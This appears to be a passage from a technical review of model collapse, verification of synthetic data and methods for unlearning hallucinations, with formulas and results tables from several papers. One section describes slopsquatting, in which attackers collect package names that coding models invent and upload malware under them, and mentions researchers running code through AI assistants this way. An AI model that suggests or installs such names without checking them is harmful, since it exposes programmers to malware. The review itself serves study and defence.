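Simple programs can also make systematic errors. The same paper cites an audit of programs that check a model's answer against a reference answer. The programs' results varied by 41.3 percentage points across rewritten versions of correct answers. The remaining errors clustered around spacing and punctuation, so they would recur on the same kinds of answer.

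### How good does a checker have to be?

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, give an exact answer for a simple case. A generator labels examples with one of two labels, and a share p of its labels are wrong. A checker, which they call a verifier, keeps a correct label with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. The model trained on the surviving labels learns the right rule, given unlimited data, as long as p stays below the breakdown point

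p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

Under the formula, the model learns the truth if most of the labels that survive checking are correct, and the exact opposite if most are wrong. The surviving correct labels make up (1 − p)φ of the original examples and the surviving wrong ones pψ, and the two are equal when p = p*. With no checking, φ and ψ are both 1, so the generator can be wrong up to half the time. A checker that keeps 95% of correct labels and 20% of wrong ones raises this limit to 83%.

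Applied to a single fact, the formula shows why shared falsehoods are so damaging. Take the bridge whose correct year, 1931, appears on three museum pages while twelve generated pages give 1913. The error share for this fact is 80%, just under the limit of 83%. On average, the checker keeps 2.85 correct pages and 2.4 false ones, so 1931 narrowly wins. But suppose the checker has itself learned 1913, and for this bridge it keeps 5% of correct pages and 95% of false ones. The limit drops to 5%, and 1913 wins easily. The checker's average performance over all facts could still look excellent. (This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes unlimited examples.)

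Feng and colleagues tested the idea on a problem whose correct answers they could compute. They trained a small model to take a 5 × 5 matrix and predict its eigenvalues, which are numbers that summarise what the matrix does. The model's single best guess was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of matrices. When it proposed 50 answers, at least one was that accurate for 60.4% of matrices, but the one it rated most probable was that accurate for only 19.2%. The model could produce good answers, but the probabilities it assigned didn't reliably identify them.

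New models trained on 10 million unchecked answers did worse than the generator, even though the generator had learned from only 200,000 correct examples. A perfect checker nearly doubled the accuracy. The new models overtook the generator once p* reached about 0.65, which corresponds to a checker that keeps every correct answer and 54% of the wrong ones. This threshold is encouragingly low, and lower than the theory predicts for a generator that is wrong about 80% of the time. p* therefore seems to be better for choosing between two checkers than for predicting exactly when new models will overtake the generator.

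Feng and colleagues had Llama-2 summarise news articles and tested several ways of selecting the summaries for training. Training on the eighth of the generated summaries most similar to human-written ones produced a better model than training on the full set of human-written summaries. Selecting the summaries that Llama-3 scored as most predictable was no better than selecting at random, although Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2. Llama-2's own predictability scores worked better, so a stronger model is not necessarily better at screening. The study measured similarity by shared words, so it doesn't show whether any of these methods removed false statements.

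### What a biased checker does over several rounds

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, study the effect of using the same imperfect checker to screen every generation of synthetic data. In their theory, a model estimates the slope of a line, generates new points and retrains on those that lie close enough to the checker's reference line. They prove that every round moves the model towards that reference line, whether or not it is correct.

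Suppose the true slope is 10, the checker's is 11 and the model starts at 7. If each round halves the distance to the checker, the model's slope goes to 9, 10, 10.5 and 10.75, and approaches 11. Its error falls from 3 to zero in two rounds, then rises toward 1. A developer who stopped after two rounds would see only improvement. If the model had started at 9.5, its error would have grown from 0.5 to nearly 1.

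A stricter checker speeds up this process but doesn't change its end result. In *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, Sheen and Zhou (2026) likewise prove for linear models that a tight enough check shrinks the influence of the model's initial error by a constant factor each round. They also find that the same check can have different effects when the developer retrains only part of the model, because errors in the frozen part affect which examples pass.

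Yi and colleagues found the early gains in experiments. They trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the best tenth of its own output. With a checker trained on 60,000 real digits, the images improved quickly and then levelled off slightly below the quality of those from a model trained on all 60,000. With weaker checkers, progress stopped earlier or reversed. A small language model retrained on its best news summaries for 15 rounds also improved and then levelled off. However, its checker compared each summary with a human-written one, and a developer who already had human summaries for every article would have little need for generated ones.

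Some research on reinforcement learning seems to suggest that checkers can be less accurate. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trains models to write code while deliberately corrupting the verdicts on their programs. But its controlled tests draw new random errors each time a problem comes up, so a program that wrongly passes once will probably fail the next time. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't represent persistent blind spots. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, also distinguishes random errors from wrong labels that follow the model's own mistakes, and uses the distinction to reconcile seemingly conflicting results. A checker that has learned the same falsehoods as the generator makes the second kind of error, which is more dangerous.

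*Checking the Checkers* recommends measuring how often a checker accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones on the model's own output, at the start and end of training. Developers who screen generated text could use the same test, ideally with separate error rates for rare facts.

### Ignoring the tokens a model already predicts

A developer who can't tell which text is generated can still change how the model learns from it. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues noticed that a model gives higher probabilities to tokens in its own text than to tokens in text it hasn't seen. Their method, ForTIFAI, therefore skips tokens that the model already predicts with confidence. Ordinary training penalises the model by −ln p for each token, where p is the probability it gave to the correct one. ForTIFAI uses

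loss = −ln p if p ≤ 0.9, and 0 if p > 0.9.

Training can skip tokens that the model already predicts with confidence above a threshold, which should stop common phrases from crowding out rare ones. The threshold has to be chosen carefully, because in a simulation with a bell curve, a value of 0.85 delayed the loss of variety, but 0.80 could make the spread grow without limit.

Of the training changes described here, ForTIFAI is the only one whose developers tested factual accuracy. They used the six-stage loop and the test of true and false continuations from their main experiment. At the last stage, the Llama model scored 71.4% with ForTIFAI and 69.2% without it, and the Gemma model scored 69.7% and 68.1%. But ForTIFAI was already ahead by 0.8 and 0.5 points after the first stage, when all the training text was human-written, so about a third of its final advantage has nothing to do with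 generated text.

The benefit was clearer for the Llama model's oldest facts, on which its score dropped below 75% after three generations instead of between the first and second. The paper's summary describes this as a tolerance for 2.3 times as much synthetic data, but its conclusion gives 1.7 times.

ForTIFAI can improve retention without keeping falsehoods out. Suppose a generated page wrongly says that a bridge opened in 1913, and the model gives that year a probability of 5%. ForTIFAI skips the surrounding words that the model already predicts confidently, but trains the model fully on the date. It would skip the date only once the model gave it a probability above 90%, and by then the model would already have learned the falsehood.

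### Filters that pull a model back

Han, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, train a small neural network to give each generated data point a weight. The network learns from points labelled good or bad, and it pays an extra penalty if the weighted data don't bring the next model closer to the truth. For a model with a single number to estimate, the condition is

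(new error)² ≤ (1 − c) × (old error)²,

where c lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the error, so that a model that has drifted further gets a stronger pull. If c is 0.2, the squared error must fall by at least a fifth, before the next round of sampling adds some noise.

The method requires someone to know which direction to steer the data in. In the experiments, Han and colleagues drew points from simulated bell curves and labelled the 70% nearest the true average as good. A filter trained on these labels kept the estimated average close to the true one, while unfiltered estimates drifted away. This is unsurprising, because the labels were based on the true average. Keeping the points nearest the centre could also remove rare cases at the edges, but the experiments involved no text or facts and tracked only the average, not variety.

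The theoretical result is slightly weaker than the paper's abstract claims. The abstract says that errors converge even when every generation uses the same amount of data, but the proof assumes that sampling noise shrinks to zero. The paper justifies this assumption by letting the amount of data grow, however slowly. That would still improve on an earlier result for unfiltered training, which required the data to grow faster than linearly with the number of generations.

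### Sampling temperature and Dreaming Learning

The settings used to generate text also affect how much it harms models trained on it. Drayson and colleagues compared six ways of choosing tokens in an experiment that used no human text after the first generation. After nine generations, SmolLM2's perplexity had risen from 13.4 to 88.9 with beam search, but only to 14.8 with plain sampling from the model's probabilities. This supports the suspicion that beam search exaggerated the collapse in Shumailov and colleagues' experiment.

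*Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning* (Benati, Londei and colleagues, 2026) explains why favouring likely tokens is harmful. At temperature T, a model raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the next word has an 80% chance of being "opened" and a 20% chance of being "closed", a temperature of 0.7 changes these to 88% and 12%. A successor that learned those probabilities and generated text at the same temperature would produce 94% and 6%, and the next one 98% and 2%.

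Keeping the old data may not be enough to prevent model collapse. Benati and colleagues trained a small language model on novels and let its output accumulate alongside them in the training data. The model's error on other books hardly rose when the output was generated at a temperature of 1, but rose about 90 times as fast at 0.7.

Their remedy is to have the model "dream" during training. It writes some text at a temperature above 1, which makes unlikely words more likely, and learns from that text as well:

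total loss = ordinary loss + α × loss on dreamed text.

A temperature of 1.5 would change the probabilities above from 80% and 20% to 72% and 28%. This counteracts the sharpening and keeps rare words from vanishing. In a simulated process with ten states, it largely prevented the drift over 5,000 generations. The small language model also stopped getting worse.

The results for GPT-2 were much weaker. After 15 generations of text written at a temperature of 0.8, perplexity on Wikipedia was about 980 with dreaming and 1,960 without. Even with dreaming, the model predicted Wikipedia very badly. Dreaming also roughly doubles the computation needed to generate text during training.

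A higher temperature isn't always better. In Drayson and colleagues' experiment, GPT-2's perplexity was 58.6 with plain sampling (a temperature of 1) and 44.6 at a temperature of 0.9. Plain sampling kept the vocabulary varied, but the text became incoherent.

Benati and colleagues measured how well the models preserved probabilities and predicted text, but did not test factual accuracy. Dreaming could plausibly make factual errors more common. If a model gives the bridge's correct year a probability of 80%, dreamed text will contain wrong years more often than the model's ordinary output does, and the model then trains on them. A method that protects rare words also protects unlikely mistakes, because it has no way to separate them from rare truths.

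## What does it mean to unlearn a hallucination, and how is it done?

Unlearning a hallucination means changing a trained model so that it stops giving a false answer. Most methods run training in reverse on examples of wrong answers and use other examples to preserve the rest of the model's behaviour. In the first test on hallucinations, the hallucination rate fell by about three-quarters, but mainly because the model stopped answering. Later methods are more stable and have worked well on image descriptions, where a program can identify the invented part of an otherwise correct answer.

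### When there is no training example to remove

Researchers developed unlearning mainly for privacy and copyright. Someone asks a company to delete their data, and the company wants the model it would have had without that data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, state this aim precisely. If D is the training data and F is the forget set (the examples to remove), unlearning succeeds when

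distance(unlearned model, model retrained on D without F) ≤ τ,

where τ is a small tolerance. Exact unlearning, with τ at zero, is rarely possible for large models.

This definition fits only some hallucinations. The twelve generated pages that give the bridge's opening year as 1913 would make up a forget set, and a model retrained without them should give 1931. But DeepSeek-V3 was probably never trained on a page that gave Kalai's birthday as 3 July. If so, the forget set for that guess is empty, and retraining without it changes nothing.

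Deleting data can cause hallucination. If a developer removes every page about the bridge, the retrained model may guess the year. Yoon and colleagues accept this, because their definition concerns the influence of data and doesn't require factual accuracy.

Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, set a looser goal. Their forget set consists of questions with wrong answers, which need not come from the training data or from the model itself. After unlearning, the model's answers should differ as much as possible from those wrong answers, and the effect should carry over to similar questions.

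### Is it enough that the model stops answering?

Yoon and colleagues think this looser goal needs another name. They suggest calling it suppression when a developer makes a given answer less likely, and refusal when a developer trains the model to reply "I don't know". They are partly concerned about testing, because many researchers measure unlearning by how rarely a model gives the reference answer, and a model that refuses every question scores perfectly.

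The data may still influence the model after unlearning. Yoon and colleagues describe a developer who trains a model on another company's generated maths solutions without permission, and later has to remove them. The model might refuse to solve any of the original problems but keep the general skill it gained from the solutions.

One could argue that suppressing a hallucination is enough, because only a model's output can mislead anyone. Yoon and colleagues agree that suppression is often sufficient when a developer only wants to control what users see. The argument is stronger for hallucinations than for private data. A user who never sees the year 1913 isn't harmed by it, but an attacker might still extract a medical record that the model no longer produces in ordinary use.

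But suppression has to work however the user words the question. In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025), one method cut the probability of the unwanted answers by 58% on questions much like those used for unlearning, but by only 5% on questions in the least similar format. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026), models also made many errors on the exact questions used for unlearning, but far fewer when new questions put the same claims differently. A model treated this way might no longer answer "1913" when asked when the bridge opened, yet still say it was five years old in 1918.

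Researchers define "unlearning" differently. Yoon and colleagues use it for removing the influence of particular examples. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, call that "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for removing everything of the kind that the examples represent. Work on hallucinations nearly always has this wider goal, so its tests need questions that the model didn't see during unlearning.

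### Unlearning or editing?

Editing replaces a false answer with a true one, for example by training the model to give 1931 as the year a bridge opened. This requires the developer to know the right answer to every question the model gets wrong. Unlearning requires only the wrong answer, which is often much easier to collect because a user can report a wrong date without knowing the correct one.

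The disadvantage is that the developer doesn't choose what replaces the removed answer. Suppose a model gives the wrong year, 1913, a probability of 60%, the correct year, 1931, a probability of 25%, and other years 15%. If unlearning removes 1913 and the remaining years keep their proportions, 1931 rises to 62.5% and the model answers correctly. But a model that never learned the correct year can only move to another wrong one, unless it has learned to abstain.

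The right remedy depends on the cause of the error. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) compares a model's text with trusted evidence, marks the unsupported passages and traces them to the parts of the network that produced them, so a developer can edit those parts. According to the paper, correction may be more appropriate if the model lacks the fact or a search tool retrieved the wrong material.

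### Gradient ascent

The basic method of unlearning is gradient ascent. Ordinary training lowers the loss −ln p on each token, and gradient ascent raises it:

θ ← θ + λ∇(−ln p).

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, ∇ for the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and λ for the size of the step. Each step applied to the answer "1913" makes the model less likely to give that answer.

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, because the loss has no upper limit. The loss is 0.5 when the model gives the answer a probability of 60%, 4.6 at 1% and 13.8 at one in a million. The procedure therefore keeps changing the model long after the answer has practically disappeared.

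Stopping training early doesn't solve the problem, as Yao and colleagues found when they tried to keep OPT-1.3B from giving harmful replies. After about 200 batches of examples, the loss had passed 60 but the model still gave harmful replies. After about 1,000, it produced nonsense, even for ordinary questions. When asked which language all people in Europe speak, it repeatedly printed the heading for an answer but never gave one.

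### A three-part update

Yao and colleagues therefore combined gradient ascent with two other kinds of training:

θ ← θ − ε₁∇L_wrong − ε₂∇L_mismatch − ε₃∇L_normal.

L_wrong is the usual loss on the wrong answer with its sign reversed, so lowering it is gradient ascent on the usual loss. L_mismatch is the usual loss on an unrelated answer. For example, the model might learn to answer the question about the bridge with a sentence about penguins. L_normal is the KL divergence between the original and current models' probabilities on normal questions, and lowering it keeps the two models close. Each of the three ε values sets the weight of one loss.

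The mismatched answers are grammatical, so training on them helps the model keep writing proper sentences. They can also help when the model is almost certain of a falsehood. The gradient of the loss, g, is then close to zero, so one step of gradient ascent raises the loss by only about λg². A mismatched answer whose gradient, h, points the opposite way adds about λgh to that increase. If g is 0.01 and h is 1, this addition is a hundred times as large as the increase from gradient ascent.

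Yao and colleagues also found that the normal questions should have the same format as the questions with wrong answers. If the wrong answers are to short questions and the normal text comes from novels, the model may learn only to respond differently to short questions.

### What the first experiment found

For the test on hallucinations, Yao and colleagues took wrong answers from HaluEval, a set of questions with both correct and hallucinated answers. They used 70% of the questions for unlearning and kept 20% for the final test. The normal questions came from TruthfulQA. The following results are for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

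| Llama 2 7B | Hallucination rate, trained questions | Hallucination rate, unseen questions | Diversity, trained questions | Diversity, unseen questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 49.5% | 45.5% | 0.435 | 0.473 |
| fine-tuned on books | 48% | 43.5% | 0.466 | 0.475 |
| unlearning without mismatched answers | 13% | 8.5% | 0.035 | 0.012 |
| unlearning with all three parts | 11.5% | 8.5% | 0.009 | 0.005 |

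Two smaller models improved by similar amounts. Fine-tuning on books made little difference to Llama 2, so further training alone doesn't explain the fall.

The diversity scores explain most of it. Diversity is the share of output tokens that are distinct, so 0.009 means about one distinct token in 110. Yao and colleagues print 14 of Llama 2's replies to HaluEval questions. With the full method, all 14 were blank. Without the mismatched answers, 13 were blank and the other was a number.

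The scoring rule favoured blank replies. An answer counted as a hallucination if its similarity to the hallucinated answer was 10% higher than its similarity to the correct one. A blank reply isn't much like either answer, so it was rarely counted. The remaining 8.5–13% counted as hallucinations may therefore reflect quirks of the similarity score more than false statements.

Yao and colleagues say they prefer no answer to a wrong one. They note that the model doesn't have to learn any facts, only which kind of question to leave unanswered. That is different from learning which questions it can answer correctly. HaluEval includes fairly simple questions, such as whether Julia Alvarez and Raymond Queneau were novelists, and a model that stops answering the whole set loses its correct answers too. The paper doesn't include a rate of correct answers, so the size of that loss is unknown.

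The unlearned model also gave a blank reply to one of the seven normal questions whose replies were printed, although an automatic score for the quality of its answers to such questions didn't fall. The question was where the Pilgrims first landed, and the original model had started its answer with Cape Cod.

In their experiment on harmful prompts, Yao and colleagues replaced the mismatched answers with "I can't assist it", and OPT-1.3B learned to give that reply. The same change might turn blank replies to trivia questions into "I don't know", though they didn't test it on hallucinations.

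Reverse training has damaged other models more widely. *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), which describes an entry in an unlearning competition, reports that one model answered a request for an email address with an endless row of sixes, and that its score on 50 common-knowledge questions fell from 0.88 to 0.35. The paper attributes this to repeated reverse training without any guidance towards better answers. It calls the result "model collapse", although the damage came from unlearning rather than from training on generated text.

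### Negative preference optimization

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, make unlearning more stable by weakening the push as the unwanted answer becomes less likely. They started from direct preference optimization, a post-training method that uses pairs of answers and trains the model to favour the better one. Their method keeps only the worse answer of each pair. The loss is

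L = (2/β) × average of ln(1 + r^β),

where r is the answer's current probability divided by its original probability, and β is a setting that controls how fast the push fades. This loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient from gradient ascent multiplied by

w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β).

Both r and w start at 1, so the two methods take the same first step. As the answer becomes less likely, w shrinks towards zero.

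The difference is easy to calculate for a single-token answer. A model gives each token a raw score and converts the scores to probabilities. Gradient ascent pushes the answer's raw score down with a strength of 1 − p, and negative preference optimization with a strength of w(1 − p). If the model originally gave 1913 a probability of 60% and β is 1, the strengths are as follows.

| Current probability of 1913 | Gradient ascent | Negative preference optimization |
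|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| 0.1% | 1.00 | 0.003 |

Gradient ascent changes the model most when there is almost nothing left to remove. Zhang and colleagues prove, for a simple classifier, that gradient ascent moves the model away from its starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while under their method, negative preference optimization, the distance grows only with the logarithm of that number. Taking ten times as many steps moves the model ten times as far under gradient ascent, but adds only a roughly fixed distance under negative preference optimization. As the method's parameter β approaches zero, this advantage disappears and the two methods become the same.

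Zhang and colleagues tested the method on TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 authors invented by GPT-4. They trained a Llama 2 chat model on all 200 authors, tried to make it forget some of them, and compared it with a second model trained without those authors. They counted forgetting as meaningful if a statistical test of the difference between the two models gave a p-value above 0.05, although failing to find a difference doesn't prove that none exists.

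When the task was to forget 10% of the authors, only one method passed this test while largely preserving the model's other abilities. It combined negative preference optimization with ordinary training on the retain set, the examples the model should keep. With adjusted settings, it passed even when the task was to forget 90% of the authors.

TOFU resembles one kind of hallucination quite closely, because the model has learned false biographies from known synthetic text. After unlearning, the model answered questions about the forgotten authors with fluent but incorrect details. This counts as a success in the test because a model that never saw the authors would also make things up, but it is the wrong outcome for anyone trying to reduce hallucination. *Rethinking Post-Unlearning Behavior of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that unlearning often leads to such answers in models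 that read images.

Training the model to say "I don't know" about the forgotten authors keeps it from making up new answers about them, but Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way also tended to say it in reply to common-sense questions.

### Unlearning the habits left by synthetic text

Unlearning can also target the effects of synthetic training data. In *Unveiling the Flaws*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a 2-billion-parameter model on another 300 billion tokens, 2% of which were questions and answers written by GPT-4. The model's scores on tests of knowledge, code and maths rose, but after chat training it followed instructions less well than before.

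Chen and colleagues attribute this to the uniform format of the synthetic text, in which words like "question", "answer" and "summary" recur unusually often. The model's perplexity on chat examples had also shifted and become less varied, which they compare to model collapse.

To undo the damage, they had the model unlearn 1 billion tokens of the synthetic text. In place of gradient ascent they used the loss

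−ln(1 − p),

which can't fall below zero. For a single token, it pushes the raw score down with a strength of p, so the push fades as the token becomes unlikely, much as in negative preference optimization. They gave this loss a weight of only 0.01. Alongside it they trained on ordinary text and kept the model's probabilities on that text close to their earlier values.

The table gives the model's average score on six tests before chat training. It also gives two measures taken after chat training: the share of instructions the model followed in full, and its score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10.

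| Model | Test average | Instructions followed in full | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 25.5 | 27.6% | 5.45 |
| after training with synthetic text | 32.7 | 24.0% | 5.39 |
| then 300 billion tokens of ordinary text | 31.4 | 25.2% | 5.43 |
| or unlearning instead | 32.3 | 27.9% | 5.85 |

Unlearning restored the model's ability to follow instructions and kept nearly all the gains on tests. The main loss was in maths, where the score before chat training fell from 16.6 to 11.5, though most of that gap closed after chat training. Plain gradient ascent did far worse, reducing the test average to 19.8, below that of the original model. Chen and colleagues repeated the procedure with another synthetic dataset, made up of maths solutions, and again recovered the lost ability while keeping most of the improvement in maths.

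It's less clear that forgetting caused the recovery. The unlearned model beat the original on MT-Bench, even though the original had never seen the synthetic text, so reversing the damage can't fully explain its score. A run with the same ordinary text and KL penalty, but without the forgetting loss, would have helped settle this.

This isn't unlearning by Yoon and colleagues' definition. Chen and colleagues wanted to keep what the model had gained from the synthetic text, whereas a model retrained without that text would lose some of those gains. In a shorter comparison, a model trained without the synthetic questions averaged 28.7 on the tests, and one trained with them averaged 31.1.

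The experiment also didn't measure hallucination. The forgetting loss applied to true and false answers alike, because it targeted their format. The method could in principle push a model away from false statements in its synthetic training data, but someone would first have to identify them.

### Removing invented objects from image descriptions

The false part is easier to find when a model describes an image, because a program can compare the description with the image. This may be one reason most work on unlearning hallucinations concerns such models, as *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026) notes before applying unlearning to invented software packages.

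Xing, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *EFUF*, give the example of a caption that mentions an airliner's lowered landing gear when the photograph shows none. Their method uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a phrase matches an image. They first checked CLIP against 200 hand-labelled captions. For the two models tested, at most 1.6% of objects scoring above 32 were invented, and at most 2.3% of those scoring below 23 were real.

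A developer can therefore collect examples without human labels by using only the high and low scores. The training loss is

L = L_real + λ₁L_invented + λ₂L_sentence.

L_real is the ordinary loss on clauses whose objects match the image. L_invented is the sign-reversed loss on clauses whose objects match it poorly. L_sentence is the ordinary loss on whole descriptions with high average scores, which keeps the writing coherent. In the caption, the reversed loss applies only to the clause about the landing gear.

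People then checked the descriptions from four models.

| Model | Descriptions with an invented object, before | After | Invented share of objects, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT4 | 69% | 45% | 27.3% | 12.7% |
| LLaVA | 42% | 24% | 14.7% | 7.7% |
| mPLUG-owl | 60% | 46% | 24.1% | 17.7% |
| ShareGPT4V | 31% | 14% | 9.9% | 5.4% |

Unlike Yao and colleagues' Llama 2, these models kept answering. GPT-4's informativeness ratings for their descriptions changed by no more than 1.5 points. Training MiniGPT4 took 3 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 8 to 20 hours for methods based on human preferences.

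Some of the improvement came from the same kind of filtered self-training that reduced hallucination in Mistral's biographies, rather than from unlearning. When Xing and colleagues trained MiniGPT4 only on its own well-matched descriptions, without reverse training, the share of descriptions with an invented object fell from 69% to 58%, nearly half of the full method's improvement. The benefit was much smaller in an automatic count of invented objects, so the exact contribution of this step is uncertain.

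Leaving out the whole descriptions reduced the share with an invented object further, to 39%, but made the text fragmented and largely unreadable. A developer who looked only at the hallucination rate would have chosen this version.

The models may also have learned to write more carefully without getting better at recognising what is in a picture. Their scores rose by only 0.3 to 2.2 points on POPE, a set of direct questions about whether an object is in the picture. Xing and colleagues tested only for invented objects, not for other errors such as a wrong colour or position.

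## Can a deliberate, limited collapse stop a model inventing software packages?

A deliberate, limited collapse can make a coding model invent far fewer software packages, at least on tasks that resemble its training tasks. In the best published result, the share of package names that were invented fell from 21.23% to 2.56%. The method used also suppressed the invented names directly, and this suppression accounted for most of the reduction in the larger of two models.

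### Forgetting by training on the model's own answers

Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization both train on the unwanted answer, so they reuse private data if that answer is private. Model collapse removes information without anyone specifying what to remove. *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) uses this effect to make a model forget. Its method, Partial Model Collapse, aims to collapse only the model's answers to chosen questions.

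For each question in the forget set, the current model writes several answers. A reward function scores them, and the model trains on one that scores well. The updated model then writes new answers, and the process repeats. The model also trains on the retain set in the ordinary way. Each round looks for the model p that maximises

λ × E[ln p(x | q)] + E[ln p(x̂ | q)].

The first average covers questions q and correct answers x from the retain set. The second covers questions from the forget set, where x̂ is the chosen answer. A larger λ protects the retain set more strongly.

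In the theory, the procedure picks answer i out of the sampled answers with probability

exp(rᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(rⱼ/τ),

where r is the reward. A small τ makes the answer with the highest reward almost certain to win, and in the experiments Scholten and colleagues simply took that answer. Their reward was 1 minus the word overlap with the model's original answer, so nobody had to supply a right or wrong answer to any forget question.

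Suppose a model wrongly gives 1913 as the year the bridge opened and can generate only the three answers below. In each round, it generates five answers and is trained on the one with the highest reward. If training exactly reproduces the frequencies of the chosen answers, the probabilities change as follows.

| Round | "The bridge opened in 1913" (reward 0) | "The bridge opened in 1920" (reward 0.2) | "No information is available" (reward 1) |
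|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| 1 | 59% | 31% | 10% |
| 2 | 7% | 53% | 40% |
| 3 | under 0.001% | 8% | 92% |
| 4 | practically 0 | under 0.001% | over 99.99% |

In the first round, the model trains on the original answer only if all five samples give it, which happens 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time. The answer "1920" becomes more common at first because it ranks above the original, then less common because the reply that shares no words with the original ranks higher still.

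The reward does not depend on whether an answer is true. The correct answer, "The bridge opened in 1931", also shares four of its five words with the original, so it would score 0.2, the same as the answer with the wrong year, 1920. An empty reply or random symbols would score 1.

Scholten and colleagues prove that, for every question in the forget set, the average of eʳ rises to its maximum and its variance falls to zero. The proof requires that the original model give some probability to an answer with the maximum reward, and that the forget and retain sets share no questions. It also assumes no sampling error and a model that can represent any distribution exactly.

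A model can't train on a reply it never samples, and in the example, five samples miss the 2% reply 90% of the time. In practice, Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, needed at least ten samples per question to reach the maximum reward. With fewer, it settled on answers that still overlapped with the original.

The collapse in the proof also has a different cause from the one in Shumailov and colleagues' experiment. Which answers survive depends on the reward in Partial Model Collapse, but on chance in ordinary collapse. The reward's effect is similar to that of the imperfect checker in Yi and colleagues' theory, which moved models towards its own reference line.

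### What happened to the invented authors

Scholten and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-12B on all 4,000 questions in TOFU, the test set about invented authors, then had the models unlearn the answers to 400 of the questions. They compared Partial Model Collapse with up to six other methods, including gradient ascent and negative preference optimization, and tried 100 combinations of settings for each method. For all three models, Partial Model Collapse gave the best trade-off between removing the answers and keeping other knowledge.

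Partial Model Collapse also made the forgotten answers harder to recover. The researchers drew 100 replies to each question from Llama and kept the one closest to the forgotten answer. They then repeated the test with every reply forced to begin with "The answer is:". A model trained to say "I don't know" revealed a good deal of the forgotten information when its replies began that way. After Partial Model Collapse, the closest replies had almost nothing in common with the forgotten answers in either test.

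Negative preference optimization sometimes made the forgotten answer so improbable that an attacker could identify it as the least likely option in a multiple-choice question. It also lowered the probability of words from the forget set in unrelated Wikipedia text by 0.12 on average, while Partial Model Collapse caused no systematic change.

General ability fell only slightly on most tests. MMLU scores dropped by 1.1 points for Phi-1.5, 1.2 for Llama and 2.2 for Gemma. The largest loss was 7.3 points for Phi-1.5 on a set of easy science questions, though some of that may have come from the initial training on TOFU. The models also lost ability temporarily while their answers were collapsing, so a developer who stopped training then could end up with a damaged model.

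As in Zhang and colleagues' TOFU tests, a new false answer could score as well as an honest refusal, so these results are weak evidence about hallucination. After unlearning, the models often produced new hallucinations, gibberish or statements that no information was available, and Llama typically gave an empty reply. Scholten and colleagues suggest that future rewards could penalise hallucinations and gibberish. This would require recognising hallucinations, which is much easier for software packages than for biographies.

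### Why an invented package is dangerous

A package is ready-made code that a programmer can install with one command. Anyone can upload one to the PyPI and npm registries, and neither reviews first-time uploads.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) describes how an attacker can exploit this. The attacker asks the same model that programmers use programming questions, collects the package names it suggests and checks which don't exist. The attacker then uploads malware under one of those names. When the model next suggests that name and a programmer installs the package, the attacker's code runs. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

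The attacker doesn't need access to the model's internal numbers or the programmer's computer. The 16 models that Spracklen and colleagues tested together invented 205,474 different names. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* estimates that a large search across five newer models costs about $1,160. Kovacs (2026) reports in *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* that researchers have used hallucinated names to run their own code through popular AI assistants.

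The features that make invented package names dangerous also make them convenient for unlearning. A program can look up each name, so nobody has to label examples by hand. The false part is a short, separate piece of text, and a developer can collect more examples by asking the model for more code.

### How Adaptive Unlearning works

Partial Model Collapse needs a fixed list of questions, but nobody can list every request that might lead a model to invent a package. In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen and three colleagues therefore introduce Adaptive Unlearning, which searches for new requests during training.

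The researchers start with 20 requests for Python code. The model writes five answers to each request, and they ask it which packages the code needs. A program looks up every name in a saved copy of PyPI's package list.

Suppose the model lists matplotlib, a real package for drawing graphs, and quickplot, which doesn't exist. The training then treats each token in one of three ways:

- For matplotlib, it uses the ordinary loss, which makes the name more probable.
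- For quickplot, it uses negative preference optimization, which makes the name less probable.
- For everything else, such as commas and ordinary words, it uses the ordinary loss to keep the model's writing stable.

With the weights the researchers chose, the combined loss is

L = 1.00 × L_real + 1.25 × L_invented + 1.00 × L_other.

An early version left the third group of tokens out of training. The model's coding ability dropped sharply, and some of its answers repeated themselves without ending.

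L_real causes the deliberate collapse. It trains the model on package names from the model's own output that passed the registry check, and over many rounds the model's suggestions should narrow to names that pass. L_invented is a standard unlearning loss, so the full method combines collapse with suppression.

Training runs in two loops. In each round of the outer loop, the current model writes new answers and the program checks them. In the inner loop, the model trains on those answers several times before writing new ones. Without the inner loop, the answers change before the model has learned much from them.

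The model also rewords each request once the new answers to it contain no invented packages, or after five outer rounds. The new version must describe the same task and need the same packages. The model rewords each request six times, always starting from the original so that small changes in meaning don't build up.

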